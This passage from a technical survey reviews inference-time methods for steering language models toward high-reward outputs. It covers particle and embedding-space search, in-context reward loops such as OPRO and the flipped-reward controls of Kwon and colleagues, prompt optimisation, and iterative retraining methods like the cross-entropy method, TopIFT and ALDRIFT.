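| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |

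The HumanEval results are less impressive than they look, because the scorer runs unit tests while the model writes the code, and unit tests also decide the final grade. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics and had no access to tests. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also report results for best-of-N, but they ranked its samples by their probability under the model instead of by the scorer, so these results are weak evidence about best-of-N as described here. The fairest comparison is between sequential Monte Carlo with and without lookahead, since both versions use the same scorer. Lookahead adds 2.6 to 15.3 points.

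Lookahead also uses more tokens per particle, but adding particles doesn't make up for leaving it out. On 82 of the HumanEval tasks, the version without lookahead stopped improving at 16 particles, where it solved 73%. The full method solved 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. It needs the model's output probabilities for the accept-or-reject step, as well as a scorer that can handle unfinished text.

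Selecting early can also go wrong. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that particle populations often lose diversity after resampling. If one opening scores high early, its copies can take over the population, and later steps can't bring back the openings that resampling discarded.

### Searching in continuous inputs

A search can change the vectors that a frozen model computes with instead of changing words. These vectors allow arbitrarily small changes, so the search can move gradually in a promising direction.

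AISP, from Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues' *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (2025), adds a vector to the model's last hidden state at every position, as MISVO does. TIDE, from Saglam and Kalogerias's *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), changes the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's first layer. Saglam and Kalogerias's *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of search to prompts that contain worked examples. None of these methods changes a weight or uses backpropagation, but all need more access to the model than a text-only service gives.

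| Method | Queries | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AISP | 32 rounds of 32 scored outputs | Last hidden states and output layer |
| TIDE | N + 1 scored outputs per step, for about 3 steps or fewer on average | Input embeddings |
| *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* | N + 1 passes through the model per step, with no text generated | Input embeddings and log-probabilities |

AISP keeps a current best guess u, which consists of one vector for each position and starts at zero. In each round it draws 32 random perturbations v₁, v₂, … centred on u, generates a text with each and scores the texts. The new u is the weighted average of the perturbations, with weights

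wᵢ ∝ exp(T · Rᵢ − ((1 − α)/σ²) · u·vᵢ).

The first term favours perturbations that led to a high reward. The second corrects for drawing the samples around u instead of around zero (the unmodified model). σ² is the variance of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, weakens the correction so that the search can move further from the unmodified model. After the last round, AISP returns the best text from any round. With a single round and a very large T, it is the same as best-of-N over randomly perturbed outputs.

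Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024, which generates the same number of texts. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two reward models and 1,000 prompts from each of two preference datasets, SHP and HH-RLHF. AISP had a higher average reward in all twelve combinations. The gap ranged from 1.04, for Gemma3-4B on SHP, to 0.02, for the same model on HH-RLHF with the other reward model. When GPT-4 compared the answers, it preferred AISP's more often in all six combinations on SHP, but in only three of the six on HH-RLHF, where AISP also had two ties and one narrow loss.

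AISP starts more slowly than best-of-N and overtakes it in later rounds. The update adds only about 1% to each round's time, but the 32 rounds have to run one after another.

TIDE estimates in which direction to move the embeddings. Write X for the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) for the toxicity of the text that the model generates from them, as rated by Perspective, an external service that returns a number between 0 and 1. TIDE adds N random perturbations U₁, …, U_N to the embeddings, each scaled by a small number μ, and computes the finite-difference estimate

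g = (1/N) · Σ ((Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ) · Uᵢ.

Perturbations that raise toxicity count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so a step against g should reduce toxicity. TIDE gives every step the same length, keeps the embeddings close in direction to the originals, and stops once the score falls below 0.5. For Llama 3.1-8B, N = 16 was enough, even though each token's embedding has 4,096 dimensions. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is good enough for this task.

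The test used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The model completed each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.1, which makes it choose the most likely token almost every time. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. Perplexity under a larger model, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 4.13 to 5.53.

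The 0.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because TIDE keeps searching until a text scores below the grading threshold on the same service used for grading. Mean toxicity, which is more informative, fell from 0.495 to 0.122. RAD, a method that adjusts token probabilities with a trained reward model, reached the same value with a worse perplexity of 6.25. TIDE also kept its advantage under a different classifier, Detoxify. But Saglam and Kalogerias didn't compare it with best-of-N. Each step with N = 16 generates 17 texts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from drawing that many texts at a higher temperature and keeping the least toxic. TIDE took up to 9 seconds per prompt, against about 1 second for RAD.

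In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, the score comes from the model itself. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new question, and the score measures how well the model predicts the examples' solutions. It combines the average probability of the solutions (60%), the probability of their least expected tokens (30%) and any improvement from one example to the next (10%). The search uses the same estimate as TIDE but moves towards higher scores. N was 16 for Llama 3.1-8B and 8 for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B.

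On twelve tasks built from random strings, so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge from their training, average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama, from 65% to 72% for Qwen and from 45% to 48% for Gemma. Accuracy didn't fall on any task, but it didn't improve on tasks that required exact copying.

### Do these methods reach outputs that the base model almost never produces?

In principle, a search that builds on earlier samples can do better. Choosing among N finished draws can't make an output more than N times as likely, but this limit doesn't apply when selection is repeated. With sixteen particles and twenty rounds of selection, the twenty-choice search makes the correct output about a million times as likely. This gain requires a score that rises with partial progress, and many of the scores that are easiest to trust, such as whether a proof is correct, don't.

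The experiments provide only indirect evidence on this question, and the best evidence in favour comes from AISP. With the same number of texts, AISP achieved higher rewards on average than best-of-1,024, which typically returns an output from roughly the top thousandth of the base model's distribution. Kanai and colleagues also found that the perturbation changed the model's top choice for the next token for about 10% of tokens in the early rounds and more often later, which allows texts that are improbable under the base model. However, part of AISP's advantage may come from the baseline, which used a standard sampling method that never picks the least likely tokens.

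Other methods stay closer to the base model by design. QAlign's acceptance rate of about one half implies a fairly mild tilt. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues go further and raise the base model's probabilities to the fourth power before applying the reward. An answer that was 90 times as likely as another becomes about 66 million times as likely. Their method is good at finding correct answers that are already fairly probable, but it makes rare ones harder to reach.

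In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, such a search helped Gemma unevenly. Of two tasks where the model started at 3% accuracy, one rose to 12% and the other didn't change. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the search helps only where the model already has some hidden ability. But on a third task, classifying the format of a string, accuracy stayed at 7% even though Gemma reached 85% with DEmO, a method that shows the model each example separately.

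## Can a model learn from scores written into its prompt?

The searches described so far choose each new attempt by a fixed rule, such as an acceptance probability or a weighted average. A language model can also choose the next attempt itself if its prompt includes the scores. After each answer is scored, the model gets a new prompt containing the task, its earlier answers and their scores.

Answers can improve over the rounds even without scores, because the model can copy parts of earlier answers or avoid repeating them. The main disagreement about this method is how much of the improvement comes from the scores.

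### OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop called OPRO (optimization by prompting). The prompt describes the problem and lists the 20 best solutions so far with their scores, from worst to best. The model proposes up to eight new solutions, a program scores them and updates the list, and the process repeats.

One of their small tasks was fitting a line. They picked a slope w and an intercept b, generated 50 noisy points from that line, and had the model guess w and b from the scores of earlier guesses, where lower scores were better. They left the formula for the score out of the prompt because a model can often use it to solve the problem directly. The search started from five random pairs, with both numbers between 10 and 20. When the true pair was (15, 14), GPT-4 needed 4 steps and 17 different guesses on average. When it was (36,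 −1), far outside the starting range, GPT-4 needed 50 steps and 116 guesses. If the score had fallen as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to try (8, 4) next, which amounts to estimating the slope of the score from its values alone.

The method did worse on larger problems. With 10 cities, all three models found the shortest round trip every time. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the shortest one, GPT-3.5-turbo's were 133% longer and those of Google's text-bison were 220% longer. A simple rule that builds a route by inserting one city at a time came within 10% of the shortest. According to Yang and colleagues, such failures happen because large problems don't fit into the prompt, and because the model gets stuck on bumpy functions, where it can't find a direction that improves the score.

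The main application was writing instructions for another model, using that model's accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) as the score. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave 80.2% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step". Here too, a small change in the input can change the score a lot. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" means nearly the same thing but gave only 49.4%.

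Two checks suggest that the history in the prompt matters. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test. OPRO found one that scored 76.3% within six steps of eight instructions each. Hiding the scores but keeping the instructions in the same order also led to worse instructions, so the model seems to have used the scores. But the program also used the scores to keep only the 20 best instructions, so even a model that ignored them would have had better and better examples to imitate.

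### OPRO with small models

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the instruction-writing experiment with weaker models. Each model both wrote the instructions and solved the problems. The baselines were "Let's think step by step" and the same phrase with two worked examples. Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, was:

| Model | "Step by step" | With two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
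| LLaMa-2-7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| LLaMa-2-70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimise in this way, but the results in the table are more mixed. LLaMa-2-7B improved with the instruction "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The search with LLaMa-2-70B, a model ten times larger, produced the same phrase but ended 11 points below the simplest baseline.

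Other results do suggest that the models couldn't do the job. In the line-fitting task, LLaMa-2-13B replied that gradient descent wasn't working and asked for help finding a better pair. The same model's final accuracy also ranged from 10% to 31% depending on which of four wordings the request used.

All of these models are from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### The case that rewards are enough

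*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that language models carry out reinforcement learning within the prompt. Its loop keeps every earlier answer that fits in the prompt, good or bad. It can alternate between asking the model for a completely different answer and asking for one with a higher reward.

Their clearest result is on the Game of 24, where the model has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions step by step. With a different prompt, it rated each step by whether the remaining numbers could still make 24: 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". After 50 rounds, the loop had found a correct solution at least once for 90% of 100 problems. Best-of-50 solved 49%, even though it used the true answer to pick the best output. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers in words,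 solved 47%.

A single attempt succeeded 6% of the time. If that rate were the same for every problem, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-50 solved only half, so the base model must almost never solve the other half. The loop solved many of those problems, which is good evidence that the loop as a whole can find answers that the base model rarely produces.

On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100 with the loop and 75 with best-of-N. In a creative writing task, an automatic judge preferred the loop's texts to those of best-of-N 94% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because a single answer written after long reasoning did better against the loop than best-of-N did. The ratings that best-of-N used to choose its texts probably predicted the judge's preferences poorly.

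Song and colleagues also designed a task that the model couldn't solve from memory. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had it write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the output. The loop's score rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds, while best-of-1,024 reached 0.44. This looks like learning from numbers, because the reward was the only source of information about the real abstracts. However, recall doesn't penalise extra text, so longer abstracts tend to score higher. A run with random rewards would show how much of the rise came from the texts changing or growing over the rounds, but they don't report one.

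### What happens when the rewards are wrong?

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing kind of control. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. The model was Qwen-3.5-9B, and the loop ran for 10 rounds on ScienceWorld and 50 on the programming tasks. They compared the true rewards with three alternatives:

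- Flipped rewards label the best attempts as the worst and the reverse. A model that follows the numbers should imitate bad attempts and do worse than it would with no history at all.
- Random rewards keep a number next to each attempt but make it uninformative.
- With no rewards, the model sees only its earlier attempts.

With true rewards, the loop clearly beat independent attempts on all three benchmarks. With flipped rewards it did almost as well, doing slightly worse on the programming tasks. Random rewards and no rewards gave practically the same curves as true rewards.

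At the end of the runs, performance with true rewards was 2.8 percentage points higher than with random ones on MBPP+, 0.5 points higher on HumanEval+, and 0.8 points lower on ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for MBPP+ ranges from −4.2 to 9.8 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

In the full loop, changing the rewards also changes the later attempts, which then become part of the history. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed history. Each model saw the same five attempts at a task every time, with only the rewards changed. They tested six models on 60 programming tasks each:

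| Model | No improvement over an empty history | Improvement, but true rewards not best | Improvement, with true rewards best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |

True rewards beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 of 360 cases, but this count is weaker evidence than it looks. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first by chance in about a third of the 147 cases with an improvement, or roughly 49. The actual number is much lower, so ties must have been common, perhaps because many programs passed all their tests under every condition. When conditions tie for first, even a very useful reward can't show an effect.

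In the table, the two smallest models each improved on only 10 of 60 tasks, while GPT-5-mini improved on 39. Newer small models still benefit little from seeing their earlier attempts, at least in this setting.

### Imitation with a slight preference for good answers

To find out what the model does with its history, Kwon and colleagues measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program again after seeing it in the prompt. They showed it ten attempts per task and followed the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. Two programs counted as the same if they had the same structure. The shares of new outputs that repeated each attempt, in percent, were:

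| Prompt | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The followed attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| True rewards, the followed attempt placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 |

Showing the model an attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, especially the worst one. Adding true rewards shifted the model towards the best attempt and flipping them shifted it back, so the model does respond to rewards in the right direction. But a bad attempt with an accurate low score still came up more than three times as often as when the prompt didn't show it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a far larger effect than any reward.

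Without rewards, the model repeated the best attempt 0.58 times as often as the worst one. With true rewards, the ratio was 1.2, about twice as high. As a rough comparison, the target distribution would double this ratio at a tilt strength T of about 0.7 if the two rewards were a full point apart, which is milder than the T = 2 in the earlier examples. Users also can't turn up the strength of the model's preference as they can with T. Labelling every attempt a failure, or telling the model to try something different, hardly reduced the repetition.

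The content of the attempts seemed to matter surprisingly little. On MBPP, a history of real attempts gave an average reward of 0.245. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines, mixed two programs together or inserted a token that broke the syntax, the average stayed between 0.242 and 0.251. Attempts at a different task gave only 0.122. They conclude that the attempts have to be for the right task but needn't be correct. The evidence that they have to be for the right task is weaker on ScienceWorld, where attempts at other tasks did about as well as the loop's own history (−43.0 and −42.2).

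Rewards can have more effect on the model when they are written as words. On ScienceWorld, replacing the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success" gave similar results when the labels were correct, but flipping the labels now made the model do worse. Part of the problem may be that the model interprets bare numbers poorly.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Song and colleagues also tried their loop without useful rewards and report that it performed worse. One version set every reward to zero. Another removed the rewards and asked only for answers different from all earlier ones.

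Neither version answers the objection from Kwon and colleagues. The zeros in the first mark every attempt as a failure, including the good ones, so they aren't neutral. The second also drops the request for a higher-scoring answer, so it changes two things at once, though it does show that asking for variety alone doesn't explain the result. Isolating the information in the rewards would require keeping the instructions the same and shuffling the rewards among the attempts. Song and colleagues did randomise rewards in one analysis, and found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward, compared with 5% expected by chance. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one.) This shows that the numbers affect the model's internal computation, which Kwon and colleagues also accept, but not that they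 improve the answers.

Both results could still be right. Song and colleagues used larger models for their main tests, and their prompts gave a reward for each step in the Game of 24 and for each action in ScienceWorld, whereas Kwon and colleagues gave one number per attempt. A low score on the second step of a calculation shows where the attempt went wrong, which a low total does not. Different instructions are a less likely explanation for the conflicting results, because on ScienceWorld Kwon and colleagues also told the model to imitate attempts with higher rewards.

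The controlled evidence favours Kwon and colleagues for small and mid-sized models that receive one score per attempt. The improvement on the Game of 24 is too large to dismiss, but it's unclear how much of it depends on the scores being correct. Neither study tests the strongest current models.

### Letting a program choose the prompt

If models make poor use of scores in the prompt, a separate program can use the scores instead, without including them in the model's input. The program tries different prompts, scores the resulting answers and keeps the prompt whose answers score highest.

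The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best when the final answer is chosen from several. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions. Prompt 1 leads to a correct answer 40% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, while Prompt 2 succeeds 62% of the time on both. For single answers, Prompt 1 is better, with an average of 65%. With a majority vote over ten answers, Prompt 1 falls to 63% and Prompt 2 rises to 77%. Voting pushes success rates further from one half, so Prompt 1 fails even more often on the first question. Best-of-2 with a perfect scorer also favors Prompt 2, by 86% to 82%.

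Their framework, IAPO, therefore chooses the prompt and the number of samples N together, counting the cost of the samples against the reward. Its search algorithm treats each combination as an option and repeats three steps:

1. For each remaining prompt, draw answers in groups of the largest N still under consideration.
2. Reuse these answers to estimate the results for smaller N. A group of 32 also provides two groups of 16 or four groups of 8.
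3. Drop the worse half of the options.

With 25 prompts and up to 32 samples there are 800 options, and ten rounds are enough to choose a winner. Mahmud and colleagues tested IAPO on four real and two synthetic tasks, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for the real ones. IAPO did up to 25% better than choosing the prompt first and the number of samples afterwards, and up to 50% better than choosing only the prompt. Part of the larger gain comes from drawing more samples, because one of the prompt-only baselines always drew a single answer. IAPO can only select prompts from an existing list, which in these tests came from another language model.

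Scoring a prompt normally means generating answers with it. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called HIA that avoids generating most of these answers. A language model writes many edited versions of the user's prompt, and small networks predict the scores their answers would get, using only the prompt and the name of the answering model. The answering model then receives only the versions with the best predicted scores.

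In the tests, an answer had to hit a target exactly, such as a verbosity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. With 128 edited prompts and one answer, HIA succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 24% for an edited prompt picked at random and 22% for the original prompt. The margin is only about twice the variation between runs. On a second set of targets, based on political viewpoints, the filter raised the success rate from 17% to 21% in the same setup, but lowered it from 25% to 21% in a beam search over prompts.

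The advantage also faded as the number of answers grew, and random selection began to do better as that number approached 16. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the predictions are too inaccurate and that random selection gives more varied answers. The method saves money only if editing prompts is much cheaper than answering them. In these experiments the same 70-billion-parameter model did both, and it was called 128 times before each answer.

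### Showing only good answers

*Best-of-Better-N* (2026) targets cases where good answers are too rare for best-of-N to find. For each new query, the method retrieves relevant examples with high rewards and places them in the prompt, so that the model is more likely to write good answers.

This approach fits the findings of Kwon and colleagues well. A model that tends to copy what it sees doesn't have to understand the scores if the prompt contains only good examples. In their tests, a history of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one of the lowest-scoring attempts. But somebody has to find good answers to similar queries first, and for a new kind of problem there may not be any.

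## How does repeated retraining on the lowest-cost samples shift a model?

Good answers in a model's prompt affect its output only while they are there, whereas fine-tuning on them changes its weights. The next samples then come from a better distribution, and the best of them can be used to train the model again. This loop is older than language models, and most of the theory about it comes from general optimisation.

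### The cross-entropy method

The classical form of the loop is the cross-entropy method, from Rubinstein's *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999). It grew out of work on estimating the probabilities of rare events. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a network of five links with random lengths, in which the shortest path exceeds a given length about once in 75,000 trials. Plain simulation took 100 million samples and well over an hour to estimate this probability to within about 3%. The cross-entropy method first used five rounds of 1,000 samples to adjust the average link lengths so that long paths became common. It then reached the same precision in three seconds with 100,000 samples, weighted to correct for the adjustment.

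For optimisation, the method repeats three steps:

1. Draw N samples from the current distribution and score them.
2. Keep the elite samples, for example the best 10%.
3. Choose new parameters for the distribution that make the elite samples as likely as possible (maximum likelihood).

In a small example from de Boer and colleagues, the task is to find ten hidden bits, 1111100000, using a black box that returns only the number of correct bits in a guess. Each round draws 50 guesses from a distribution made up of ten independent probabilities, one for each position, and keeps the best five.

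| Round | Lowest elite score | Probability of a 1, positions 1–5 | Probability of a 1, positions 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

The search takes 150 guesses, while random guessing takes 1,024 on average. (Trying the bits one at a time takes only 11, so the example illustrates the mechanics and not a hard problem.)

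Positions 2 and 4 moved the wrong way in the first round and recovered in the second. Position 5 went immediately to 1.0 because all five elite samples had the same value there. If that value had been wrong, the position would have stayed wrong permanently, because the distribution could no longer produce the right one. When elite samples have seven of ten bits right, the probability that all five are wrong at a given position is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the probability that this happens in at least one of the ten positions is roughly 2%.

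The usual remedy is smoothing, which sets the new parameters to a weighted average of the refitted and old ones. De Boer and colleagues got the best results when they gave the refitted parameters a weight α between 0.4 and 0.9.

*A Model Reference Adaptive Search Method for Global Optimization* (2007) puts the method in a more general framework. It defines a sequence of reference models, ideal distributions that increasingly concentrate on the best solutions, and fits the sampling distribution to each in turn. Hu, Fu and Marcus (2005), in *Stochastic Optimization Using Model Reference Adaptive Search*, extend this to noisy scores. Their version draws a share of every round's samples from the initial distribution, so no solution ever becomes impossible to sample.

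Hu and colleagues report a proof that their search converges to the global optimum if the number of samples per round keeps growing and the distribution belongs to a natural exponential family, such as the normal or the binomial. *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (2007) proves that a popular version of the cross-entropy method finds an optimum with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

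These results describe long-run behavior and don't give the number of samples needed for a given precision. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a noisy function of two variables took an average of 54,000 evaluations, and one of five variables took 10 million. The proofs also don't cover neural networks, which are not exponential families and only roughly match the samples they train on.

### TopIFT

Awasthi and colleagues apply the loop to generative models and call it TopIFT. Its three settings are the number m of samples to keep, the number M of draws for each sample kept, and the number Q of rounds.

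1. Start with the base model as L₀.
2. In round r, draw m·M samples from the previous model, Lᵣ₋₁.
3. Compute the cost d(s) of every sample.
4. Keep the m samples with the lowest costs.
5. Fit a new model Lᵣ to these m samples.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after Q rounds with the model L_Q.

For a language model, fitting means fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the training texts.

Each round keeps the lowest-cost 1/M of its samples, so selection compounds over the rounds. With perfect fitting and a large m, the model after Q rounds would be the base model restricted to the lowest-cost 1/M^Q of its outputs. For M = 10 and Q = 6, this is the lowest-cost millionth, which in the twenty-choice problem is essentially the one correct output. This takes 60·m samples, or 60,000 if m is 1,000, compared with about a million for best-of-N.

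### Soft selection leads to the target distribution

The sharp cutoff in step 4 makes TopIFT hard to analyse. Awasthi and colleagues therefore consider a softer version, which keeps each sample with probability

exp(−τ · d(s)), where τ = ln(M)/D

and D is the maximum cost. Even the most expensive output survives with probability 1/M, so at least m of the m·M samples survive on average.

The samples kept in the first round follow L(s) · exp(−τ · d(s)), up to normalisation. If the new model reproduces this distribution exactly, the second round multiplies it by the same exponential factor, which gives L(s) · exp(−2τ · d(s)). After r rounds the exponent is −rτ · d(s), so the model reaches the target distribution when rτ equals the tilt strength T.

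In the earlier three-output example, the costs of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, so D = 2. Setting M = e² ≈ 7.4 gives τ = 1, and each round then adds 1 to the tilt strength:

| Round | Output A | Output B | Output C | Draws per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
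| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.1 |

Getting one survivor in each round takes about 15 draws in total, while rejection sampling from the base model takes 94 for one sample at T = 5. Refitting needs more than one survivor per round, so retraining isn't worthwhile in an example this small. But the gap between the two counts widens quickly as the target moves further from the base model.

### How good outputs get lost

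Hard selection can permanently remove an output that is both rare and good. Suppose TopIFT draws 50 samples per round in the three-output example, keeps five, and fits the new model by setting each output's probability to its share of those five. There is a 61% chance that C doesn't appear in the first 50 draws, in which case the new model gives it a probability of zero and later rounds can never sample it.

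Smoothing with α = 0.7 lowers the chance of never finding C only from 61% to about 49%. C keeps 30% of its old probability after each round in which it doesn't appear, so it falls from 1% to 0.3% and then to 0.09%. A language model gives every text some probability, so C can always reappear, but a probability of one in a billion has much the same effect as zero.

Soft selection has no sharp cutoff, but it still depends on accurate fitting. Each round starts from the previous fitted model, so errors multiply. If every fit makes some region half as likely as it should be, the region is about a million times too rare after twenty rounds. The cost can't correct this, because it compares outputs with each other and contains no information about their probability under the base model.

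### ALDRIFT

ALDRIFT, the main algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, corrects the samples before every refit. It takes the sample size m and the final tilt strength T as inputs, and sets M = m².

1. Start with τ = 0 and the base model L.
2. Raise τ by 1/D, without going above T.
3. Draw a starting output s from the previous model, which we write as L₋.
4. Run the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for M steps, proposing a fresh output s′ from L₋ at each step.
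5. Keep the last output of the chain. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m such outputs.
6. Fit a new model to the m outputs. Return to step 2 unless τ has reached T.

The acceptance probability in step 4 is

min(1, (w(s′)/L₋(s′)) / (w(s)/L₋(s))), where w(s) = L(s) · exp(−τ · d(s)).

Since w is the current target without its normalising constant, w/L₋ is proportional to the coverage ratio, so the chain tends to stay at outputs that the previous model produces too rarely. Suppose the target is the one for T = 2, which gives C a probability of 26%, and the previous model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The chain always accepts a move to C. From C, it accepts 33% of proposed moves to A and 30% of those to B. In the long run it spends 26% of its time at C, even though only 10% of the proposals are C.

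The weights w always refer to the original base model. An error in one round's fit makes the next chain slower but doesn't change the distribution the chain converges to.

An earlier paper, *Annealing adaptive search, cross-entropy, and stochastic approximation in global optimization*, also builds on the cross-entropy method and model reference adaptive search, and addresses the difficulty of sampling from a sequence of increasingly tilted distributions. Awasthi and colleagues add the correction step and a finite-sample analysis.

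TopIFT works without output probabilities, but the correction needs the exact probability of each output under both the base model and the latest fitted model to compute the acceptance probability. Awasthi and colleagues list removing this requirement as an open problem.

### Coarse learnability

ALDRIFT works only if the fitted model produces everything important in the target often enough for the chain to find it. Awasthi and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption called coarse learnability.

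Let p be the target at some τ, and let L′ be the model fitted in that round. For any K above some polynomial in D and T, and any ε and δ between 0 and 1, there must be a sample size m, polynomial in K/δ and ln(1/ε), with the following property. If L′ is fitted to m samples from a distribution p̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[p(s)/L′(s) > K] ≤ O(TV(p̂, p)) + ε,

where s is a draw from the target p. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It appears in the formula because the training samples may follow the target only approximately.

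The fitted model may produce an output up to K times less often than the target would, and may exceed that factor only on a set of outputs that the target almost never produces. With K = 100, for example, the model may produce an output once in 10,000 draws when the target would produce it once in 100. The model may overproduce bad outputs by any amount, because the chain can reject them.

Although the assumption is weak about accuracy, it is strong about rare outputs. In ordinary density estimation, the error typically shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/m. Here the sample size depends on ln(1/ε), and reducing ε from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles this logarithm. The best outputs may start out exponentially rare, so a learner with an error of 1% could drop all of them and still meet its guarantee.

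Theories of reinforcement learning also use coverage conditions, but they usually require the original data or model to cover the desired outputs. Coarse learnability only requires each newly fitted model to cover the current target, so the base model's coverage of the final target can be very poor.

### Theorem 1

Awasthi and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, under coarse learnability, ALDRIFT needs polynomially many samples in T and D. With high probability, the distribution of its final corrected samples is within total variation distance O(e^(−m^α)) of the target, for some constant α > 0.

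The proof follows what happens when τ rises by 1/D:

1. The target changes only slightly. The new target is the old one times exp(−d(s)/D), renormalised. Costs lie between 0 and D, so this factor lies between 1/e and 1, and renormalising can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most e.
2. The previous model still covers the target. It made outputs at most m times too rare for the old target, except on a rare set with total probability η. For the new target, the factor is at most e·m.
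3. The chain therefore converges quickly. Each step shrinks the bound on its distance from the target by a factor of 1 − 1/(e·m), so after m² steps the distance is at most e^(−m/e). For m = 200 this is about 10⁻³².
4. The rare set almost never interferes. The previous model produces it with probability at most η/m, so the m³ proposals in a round include one of its members with probability at most m²·η.

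The error after a round is thus at most e·η + e^(−m/e), where η depends on the error of the round before. In the worst case the error grows by a constant factor each round, so it can become exponentially large in the number of rounds, T·D. The proof uses a value of m large enough that the error from coarse learnability, which is exponentially small in m, stays small despite this growth. An ordinary error of 1/m would not shrink fast enough.

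The guarantee applies to the corrected samples, not to the final model ALDRIFT returns, which only has to cover the target coarsely. Someone who wants outputs from the target itself should therefore use the corrected samples or correct new draws.

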